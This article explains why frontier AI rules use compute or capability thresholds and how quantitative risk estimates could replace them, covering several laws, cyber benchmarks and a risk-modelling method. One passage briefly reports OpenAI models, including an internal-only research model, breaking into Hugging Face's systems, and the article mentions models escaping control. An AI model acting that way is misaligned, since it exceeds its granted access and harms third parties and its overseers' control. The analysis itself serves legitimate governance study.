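# Estimating the risk of AI models directly, instead of regulating by compute or capability thresholds

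## What is the difference between a proxy threshold and a risk estimate?

Governments and AI companies use thresholds to decide which AI models need extra safety measures. A threshold is a value set in advance; when a model passes it, the developer takes on new duties or precautions. Most AI laws base the threshold on the amount of computing used to train the model, while most company policies base it on what the model can do in tests. These are called proxy thresholds because they stand in for danger, which is harder to measure. The alternative is to judge a model by a risk estimate, meaning how likely it is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be, given who can use the model and what protections surround it.

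Lawmakers worry about large harms from "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A criminal group might use a model to attack a country's power grid, or a terrorist might use one to obtain a biological weapon. More speculatively, a model might escape its developer's control and do damage on its own.

### Risk, thresholds and training compute

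In risk management, "risk" means the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity, while in everyday speech it often means only the likelihood. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses the risk-management definition, following the international standards bodies. Analysts can measure severity in deaths, injuries or money, or name an event, such as a successful cyberattack. They can estimate likelihood from past records, a calculation of how the harm would come about, or expert judgement. Either part may be a number, a range such as 1–5%, or a word such as "likely".

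Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an expected harm, which is convenient but loses information. A 10% yearly chance of 100 deaths and a 1% yearly chance of 1,000 deaths both give ten expected deaths a year, but a government might reasonably fear the second more. Rules on fatalities in other industries more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single average.

A risk estimate is a factual claim about how much harm to expect. A risk threshold is a limit that a company or regulator chooses and then compares with the estimate. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Under US aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and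 a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, the usual rule is that the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. (FLOPS means operations per second and measures a chip's speed.) Training a frontier model takes so many operations that people write the total as a power of ten. For example, 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large.

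### The chain from compute to harm

Several steps have to happen before a large training run leads to harm such as a death or a theft, and the kinds of threshold differ in which of these steps they take into account.

A compute threshold depends first on the link between compute and capability. Training uses compute to repeatedly adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Researchers have found that more compute tends to produce a more capable model, a pattern described by scaling laws. The link is loose because better methods can produce the same capability with less compute.

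Someone who would misuse the capability must then get access to it. Most of the abilities that matter here are dual-use. For example, a model that helps chemists find new medicines might also help someone find new toxins. Whether it does depends partly on release conditions, meaning who can use the model and how. A developer may publish the weights for anyone to download, offer the model to the public through a website, restrict it to vetted customers or keep it in-house. It also depends on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or watching accounts for signs of misuse.

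Risk also depends on the people who might misuse a model. Koessler and colleagues include the number of malicious actors, their capacity and their willingness to use the model among the factors that make up risk. A model that can explain every step of a biological attack adds little danger if nobody wants to carry one out, and a good deal more if several competent groups are trying to. Some harms come from the model's own conduct and need no attacker. Their risk depends mainly on what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it to do harm, and on how closely people oversee it.

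Last, the attempt has to succeed against whatever defences society has. A hospital that has patched its software or a city with a stock of vaccines will suffer less from the same attack.

A compute threshold applies to the first link in this chain, a capability threshold to the second, and a risk threshold to the last, which is the harm.

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | What it leaves out |
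|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | More than 10^25 FLOP | What the model can do, and every later link |
| Capability | What the model can do in tests | Clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen | Who can reach the model, what safeguards they meet, how many would try, how well society can respond |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | A cap on how far a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage | No link in principle, but someone must estimate all of them |

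The last column also shows why proxies are popular, since each step towards the harm brings in quantities that are harder to observe. A developer can count operations and test a model's biological knowledge, but nobody has a list of the people who would attempt bioterrorism. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of frontier developers, describes capability thresholds as a compromise because they are closer to the harm than compute and easier to measure than risk, though on their own they may miss how people will use a system after its release. The brief also mentions outcome-based thresholds, which Meta had adopted that month. These start from an intolerable outcome and a set of scenarios leading to it, and testers then ask whether the model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. This approach falls somewhere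 between measuring capability and estimating risk.

A threshold's label doesn't reliably show which kind it is. OpenAI's 2023 safety policy used the term "risk thresholds", but as Koessler and colleagues point out, it defined them by what a model could do, without the likelihood or severity of harm, so they were capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues also found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. Leaving out likelihood, one of the two parts of risk, can make a limit too strict if the people who would misuse the ability have no access to the model, or if defences have improved. It seems equally able to make a limit too lax if a modest ability stays under the limit but is released to a very large number of users.

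### Selecting a model and deciding about it

Regulators can use a threshold to identify models that deserve a closer look, or to decide whether a developer may train or release a model and with what safeguards.

A rule that selects models for closer scrutiny has to be easy to apply and hard to dispute, and it should give a result early, ideally before training begins. Some errors are acceptable, because a harmless model that is selected only means some testing and paperwork for the developer, and a regulator can keep a second route open for dangerous models that the rule misses. Errors are much less acceptable in a rule that decides whether a model is allowed, because people may die if it allows a dangerous model, and the public loses any benefits of a safe model that it blocks.

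Koessler and colleagues argue that training compute suits the initial filter because developers can measure it easily and forecast it early, but that it should never decide whether a risky activity goes ahead. They would use capability as the main trigger for further safeguards, including quick responses such as a pause. In theory, they think the decision to go ahead should be based on risk, but in 2024 they considered risk estimates too unreliable to settle it alone. The Frontier Model Forum also considers compute "at best" a first filter.

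Much of the dispute over thresholds comes from confusing their use in choosing which developers to question with their use in deciding which models may be released. Showing that compute is a poor measure of danger is a strong argument against using it to approve or forbid a release, but a weaker one against a law that uses it only to choose whom to question. Defenders of compute make the opposite mistake when they treat the ease of counting it as evidence that a model below the threshold is safe. The uncertainty of risk estimates may be a decisive objection to a rule that would ban a model at a 1.1% chance of disaster and permit it at 0.9%, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should make the estimate and weigh it with other evidence.

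Current laws mostly use compute to select which models to regulate. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The reasoning, given in Recital 111 of the Act's preamble, is that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. The Act therefore uses compute as evidence of capability, and capability as a sign of risk. As the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025) notes, the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

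New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses proxy thresholds to select developers and separately defines the risk they must address. In the amending bill, as the New York State Senate published it, compute and company revenue determine which developers owe the fullest duties. Each of them must publish a framework describing how it sets its own thresholds for capabilities "that could pose a catastrophic risk", how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews both when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A quantitative risk threshold would also need a number for likelihood. Without one, each company decides how small a chance of such an incident is small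 enough.

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has a similar design. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's aim as producing more evidence about AI risks for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies gain powers to check the companies' claims. For a law with that aim, the compute threshold mainly has to cover the companies that hold the evidence.

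### The figures now in law, and their origin

The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the American state laws use 10^26. The Commission can change the EU figure, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, despite calls from experts and EU governments (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which noted that outside analysts then estimated that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York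 adopted the same two thresholds in amendments signed on March 27, 2026, which take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois uses both thresholds too, according to the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, in an act signed on July 6, 2026 that also takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois act adds yearly independent audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the main difference from the other two states' laws.

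President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Companies developing models above it had to notify the federal government beforehand, report who held the model's weights and how they secured them, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This threshold too only selected which models the requirements covered, and did not determine whether a model passed or failed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the states enacted their laws.

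In May 2024, between the order and its revocation, governments and companies met at the AI summit in Seoul and discussed risk more than compute. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", which are thresholds for the second job, the decision. Companies could define them by model capabilities, "estimates of risk", the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other risk factors. In a separate statement, the governments said they intended to identify levels of risk that would be severe without mitigation. The signatories could therefore have stated from the start how much risk they would accept, but by February 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, capability thresholds had become the most common type in company frameworks.

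### One model, two releases

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model does well on a test of the skills needed to make a dangerous virus. The developer could publish the weights or keep the model for its own researchers. The compute and the test score are the same either way, so the model exceeds a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP in both cases, and a capability threshold set on that test also gives the same result in both.

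The same model poses a much greater risk if its developer releases the weights than if it keeps the model in-house. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, train it further to remove its refusals, and use it where the developer can't see, and the developer can't undo the release. If the model stays in-house, the people who could misuse it are mainly the company's staff, whom the company can identify and monitor, and anyone who manages to steal the weights. An estimate of the chance that a terrorist gets useful help from the model should therefore be far lower if it stays in-house, even though its test results are the same.

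The risk estimate for a model kept in-house should not be zero, and keeping it in-house may help much less against harms from the model's own conduct. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report on the incident, in which OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role".

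## How well do compute and capabilities track risk?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds only as an initial filter. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm.

### The case for counting operations

The advantages of using training compute are mostly practical. A developer can calculate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that rate, roughly 1,000 A100s would take a year to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A company has to plan and pay for a project of that size well in advance, so it can tell a regulator before training starts whether the model will exceed the threshold. The data centre's owner can confirm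 the count without learning the company's secrets.

Developers also gain fairly little by evading a compute threshold. With a given method, cutting compute to stay under the threshold usually produces a weaker and therefore safer model. And because compute costs money, the threshold spares firms that could not afford extensive testing. Transformer's late-2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* puts most weight on this last point, arguing that without a filter, regulators would have to require costly tests of dangerous capabilities for every new model, which would hurt startups most.

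Compute thresholds are useful only if compute is related to risk. To argue that it is, Heim and Koessler rely on scaling laws, which link compute to a model's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models also attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so their failures do more damage. In 2024 the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, and it seemed reasonable to expect new dangerous abilities to appear first in the biggest training runs.

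### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued against compute thresholds in a July 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Her employer, Cohere, which develops AI models, summarised the argument in a primer for policymakers. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is a poor guide to capability and that capability is a poor guide to risk.

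Cohere lists many ways to improve a model's capabilities with little extra compute, including cleaner data, fine-tuning, access to tools and training on the output of a stronger model. It also notes that some small models beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (or weights), outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because it is based on parameters rather than compute, and a developer can use a lot of compute on a small model by training it on more text.

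Cohere points out that a model's danger also depends on its training data, the setting where people use it and the safety work done on it. It contrasts compute with medical thresholds such as low birth weight, which has a direct and well-established link to harm. The primer warns that developers may game a compute threshold, and that regulators may examine large, harmless models while missing small, capable ones.

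Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what compute thresholds are for and did not accurately represent the rules that used them. But they accept many of the underlying facts. They say improvements made after the main training run can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

The objection about risk is weak against an initial filter. The objection about capability is more serious, because the filter's only purpose, according to its defenders, is to catch the most capable models. In 2024 this was mostly a worry about the future, since Transformer could still write that the leading language models had "consistently been those trained with the most compute".

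### What has changed since 2024

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were the earliest sign that capability can rise without better results from pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their loss after pretraining was about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks.

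Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of, so leaving it out seemed harmless. But a threshold that counts only pretraining would probably have treated GPT-4o and o3 the same. California's law avoids this mistake by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. No count of training compute includes the compute a model uses when someone runs it, and a user who pays for more of that can often get better results from the same model. Transformer suggested adding run-time compute to the count, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold. It admitted that the second idea, which had appeared in versions of California's vetoed bill SB 1047, was "a bit of a fudge".

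Distillation creates a different gap, because a small model trained on a large model's answers acquires some of the large model's ability without a comparable training run. The preamble to the EU's AI Act partly closes this gap by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but the passage that Heim and Koessler quote does not mention the compute used to train the larger model.

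A single compute threshold has never suited specialised models. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general figure, for models that used biological sequence data. That threshold ended when the order was revoked. Heim and Koessler would leave small specialised models to other kinds of regulation.

Better training methods now look like the largest problem. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines loss measurements OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. More compute could explain part of that, but a researcher at the evaluation group METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*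 (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish also confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so a 10^26 FLOP threshold would miss most of these models even if it counted the later stages of training.

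This is the best evidence so far that a threshold of 10^26 misses models it was meant to cover. How serious this is depends on which models fall below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that several versions of Claude Opus do, while the larger Mythos and Fable models exceed it. If that is right, the threshold still covers the strongest models but misses some that are nearly as strong.

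McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, which is harder to confirm. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in Mission Local, quotes a California emergency official who told a hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The official may have meant the compute threshold or the law's definition of a reportable incident. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, considers it far from clear whether the break-in triggered the reporting rules in California, New York or Illinois. A lower compute threshold might not have changed the outcome.

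When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described a compute threshold of 10^26 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. In October, a draft federal bill with the lower threshold leaked from Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying that the draft put the company's published policy proposals into legislative language.

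David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, immediately objected to the bill. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On November 30, he argued that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so the rule could protect the companies it is supposed to restrain, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, to an approval regime, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells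 Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).

Safety advocates attacked the same draft from the other side because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic agreed to revise it, Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft used the compute threshold only to select models.

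McCandlish's and Sacks's figures are compatible, since the 10^27 FLOP figure is for the largest models and McCandlish was describing most of one company's releases. But comparing the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP with 10^27 makes it look further from the frontier than it is. If models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than ten times the threshold.

Sacks's worry about cost is reasonable, and Heim and Koessler had anticipated it. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, more small firms will exceed any fixed compute threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But better methods also let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it, so no single figure can satisfy both concerns. The burden a low threshold puts on small firms depends mostly on the duties attached to it. A short notification to the regulator would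 burden a startup very little, but a yearly independent audit might burden it a lot. Anthropic has its own commercial interests here, but McCandlish says the lower figure would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

More efficient training also weakens the claim that outsiders can check compute. backslashN notes that many proposals for international agreements assume that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If training such a model takes less compute, inspectors have more clusters to monitor. Nesov replies that the size of this problem depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, which may still be a lot.

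OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss to set limits that developers would agree not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which a count of operations misses. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on it would have missed most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Developers could also game the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss could stay within the limit. They would still accept the limit as one measure among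 several.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability test avoids most of these difficulties. If a model can break into a network, it doesn't matter whether the ability came from a huge training run, a better algorithm or another model's answers. This is the main reason to think capability thresholds track risk more closely than compute does. However, developers can't test a model until it exists, and good tests are expensive.

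However, companies' thresholds are hard to apply. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of three leading developers. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's threshold requires enough uplift to attackers to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Neither company quantifies "reasonably hardened" or "severe". Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to risk because it is based on added harm, but it is harder to apply because no laboratory test measures harm in the world. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Google DeepMind's.

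Tests also become less useful as models improve. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, leading models had reached about 93% by the time of the comparison, so the scores could no longer be used to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Results on another test, CyberGym, depend heavily on the version. OpenAI reported 81.8% for its model GPT-5.5 on a subset of the tasks with its own testing setup, while the best result in a 2025 study of the full set of 1,507 tasks was about 20%. Because the models also differed, comparing the two results doesn't show how much progress there had been.

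### The network-attack results of April 2026

In a more demanding test, a model has to complete 32 steps in sequence to take over a simulated corporate network. Anterola and colleagues collected the results for six models. Each could use up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), except GPT-4o, whose average comes from runs with a limit of 10 million.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks |
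|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

No earlier model in the series had finished the attack, and then two did in the same month, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Only OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold for judging the result. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy had put off setting one, and the version published in February 2026 dropped the cyber category. Anthropic kept testing its models for cyber abilities, but it was not obliged to add safeguards at any score, even though its model had the better record of the two. Anterola and colleagues read California's law as penalising a developer only for breaking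 its own framework, so the law would not have supplied a threshold either.

Ten runs per model give only a rough estimate of its success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, and about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6. The ranges overlap, so ten runs each do not establish that Mythos Preview is the better attacker. Even a score of 0 in 10 is consistent with a true rate as high as 31%. The comparison also depends on the measure used. The two April models were level on average steps completed, so a threshold set on that average would have treated them alike.

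Success also depends on how many tokens the tester pays for. Performance rose steadily as testers multiplied the token budget, by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and showed no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every run at 100 million tokens might succeed at a billion, and a government or well-funded criminal group could afford a larger budget than the testers used. A capability threshold is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a token budget, and even then it describes only what the model can do within that budget.

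Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies. Extra safeguards would apply once a model's rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero, with the budget, software setup and number of runs fixed in advance. To prevent a single lucky run from triggering the rule, they require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, one success is enough to meet that requirement. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have about a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten runs. Luck can therefore still decide the outcome, though that may be acceptable for a rule that only prompts closer scrutiny. A better version would require several successes or many more runs.

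Like any capability score, even a perfect measurement of this ability would leave out the attackers and their targets. The testers also give every model the same way into the network, whereas a real attacker has to find one. Anterola and colleagues use the success rate as one input to a separate calculation of expected harm, not as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

### Rules based on the developer

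A law can also select companies by their size or spending, as California's SB 53 does in part. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to the bill to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Legislators later raised the threshold to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's September 2025 analysis, and the final law sets it at $500 million.

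Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep accounts, and a company that earns that much can afford to test its models. A revenue test also addresses much of Sacks's complaint, since a startup below the limit would avoid the heaviest duties however low the compute threshold was. But where duties apply only to developers above both a compute and a revenue threshold, as most do under California's law, the revenue test can only reduce the number of developers covered. It cannot cover a developer whose efficient methods keep its models below the compute threshold.

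Revenue is only weakly connected to danger. A company that gives away its model weights may earn very little from them, although open weights give a malicious user the most freedom. A new company with billions from investors and no product yet has almost no revenue but could still be training a frontier model. User numbers are also a poor guide to danger. Transformer objected that many such measures become available only after release, when it is too late to prevent harm. Heim and Koessler would use them to supplement compute and catch the most widely used models.

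Total spending on AI research and development might work better, because it would include the search for better algorithms and the models that a company keeps in-house. The compute count for a single released model leaves out both. McCandlish similarly wants regulators to look beyond the size of individual training runs and consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. A spending threshold would still miss a small firm that copied a leading model cheaply, and companies might divide their spending between affiliates to stay below it. Regulators also couldn't tell from total spending which of a company's models is dangerous, so they would still need tests or risk estimates for each one.

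California may rely less on thresholds to decide which companies to regulate. In November 2026, a state review recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These standards would cover companies that compute and revenue thresholds miss. But if every company had to undergo the same tests, small developers would face the costs that the thresholds were meant to spare them.

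## How is a risk estimate for a model built?

To turn a test score into a risk estimate, analysts have to connect it to a harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into two parts. Scenario building sets out the steps that lead from a hazard, such as an AI model's skill at hacking, to a harm. Risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. A capability score is only an input to the estimate. Analysts who skip the scenarios tend to measure whatever is easiest to measure, and they need the estimates to weigh one risk against another.

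Most of these researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's six-step method for both parts. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into factors, set a baseline, choose risk indicators, estimate the uplift from AI, and combine the results. SaferAI has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, but expects it to work for biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control too. Anterola and colleagues have since used the same six steps for biological weapons, but found the evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold.

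### Choosing scenarios and breaking them into factors

Each scenario combines an actor, a target and a vector, which is the type of attack. For example, a criminal gang might break into small businesses, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. Analysts take the actors, targets and vectors from established lists where they can. RAND, an American think tank, sorts attackers into five levels from hobbyists to the most capable states, and governments publish lists of critical industries. SaferAI got 560 possible combinations this way, far too many to estimate.

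To shorten the list, analysts keep the attacks that have been common in the past and drop implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded military network. They then favour scenarios in which AI could make attackers more skilled, let them attack more often, or make a new kind of attack possible. Murray and colleagues admit that their selection still leans towards familiar attacks. They think this is acceptable because their estimates cover only the next 12 months, in which new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk. But if an AI model did enable a new kind of attack, the chosen scenarios would not cover the harm it caused.

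The second step breaks each scenario into four factors:

annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The method separates the number of actors from the number of attempts because AI can affect them differently. Easier attacks may attract new criminals, and automation may let existing criminals attack more often.

The probability of success usually needs a further breakdown, because an attack has several stages. If every stage has to succeed, analysts multiply the probabilities:

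P(success) = p1 × p2 × ... × pk

Here each p is the chance that a stage succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. If the attacker instead has several alternative routes, and any one of them is enough, analysts calculate the chance that the routes do not all fail:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × ... × (1 − pk)

This formula assumes that the failure of one route doesn't make the failure of another more likely.

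Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ransom gang can get into a business through either phishing (emails that trick staff) or unpatched software. Phishing works 20% of the time and the software route 10%, so the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. The gang must then spread through the network and encrypt the files, which works 60% of the time, and the business must have no usable backup, which is true 30% of the time. The probability that the attack succeeds is 0.28 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 5%.

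Now suppose AI raises the phishing figure to 35% and the software figure to 23%. The chance of getting in rises to 50% and the overall probability to about 9%, even though AI has not helped with the later stages. The breakdown also shows where a defence would do most good. Halving the chance that the gang can spread through a network would halve the harm, whereas halving the success rate of phishing would reduce it by only about 27%, because the gang could still get in through unpatched software.

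Finer breakdowns are easier to match to particular tests, and they show which stage AI affects. But a list of specific routes will leave some out, while an expert who judges directly whether a state's hackers will get into a network can allow for methods that nobody has written down. Each extra stage that has to succeed also lowers the estimated probability. Ten stages with a 90% chance each give an overall probability of only 35%, so an analyst who includes stages the attacker could skip will underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues therefore leave out stages that are useful to the attacker but not necessary, and stop splitting once an expert could reasonably estimate each stage. For simplicity, they also set the chance of success by any unlisted route to zero, which probably makes their estimates somewhat too low.

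### Baseline, indicators and uplift

In the third step, analysts estimate the same factors for attackers who use little or no AI. They need this baseline to calculate marginal risk, the risk that AI adds. They rely on past frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and an expert in the field reviews every scenario.

SaferAI tested this review once by replacing three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario with false ones, and changing the reasons given for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. For one stage, the team's estimate was 50%, the false one was 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. This is mildly reassuring, but the expert knew that some values might be false and also disagreed somewhat with the genuine ones.

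The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises company policies that compare a new model with existing AI models, because each small increase can then seem acceptable. If five models in a row each raised harm by 20%, no single release would look alarming, but harm would end up about 2.5 times as high. SaferAI's baseline avoids this problem, but it will become harder to measure. Attackers are adopting AI, often in ways outsiders can't see, so recent data will become less useful for estimating what they could do without it. Experts at a 22-person workshop raised this difficulty, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The report suggests that experiments with recruited participants may become the only way to measure uplift.

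In the fourth step, analysts choose risk indicators, which are measurements they can use to infer the factors. The most direct evidence of uplift comes from studies in which people attempt a task with and without AI, but these are expensive, and their results apply only to the AI model the participants used. SaferAI mostly uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that a developer can run cheaply on every new model. SaferAI requires that a benchmark's tasks resemble the stage of the attack in question, that researchers accept the benchmark as a good measure, and that the best models still score well below the maximum.

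One of its main indicators was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that no longer meets the last requirement because leading models score too high on it. Replacing it would require both a new test and new expert estimates, because the existing estimates refer to particular Cybench tasks.

Those estimates come from the fifth step. Analysts rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask experts to imagine an AI model that solves it and all easier ones more than nine times in ten, but usually fails at anything harder. The experts then estimate the factor for attackers with full access to such a model. For example, they might estimate how likely a crime group would be to get into a business through phishing.

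The experts' answers give a handful of points, and analysts draw a line through them. Suppose the experts put the phishing figure at 30% for a model that can solve the third task and 40% for one that can also solve the fourth. A model whose ability falls halfway between the two tasks gets 35%, the figure in the example above. Analysts can then use the line to estimate a new model's risk as soon as they have its benchmark score. This removes one practical advantage of capability thresholds over risk estimates.

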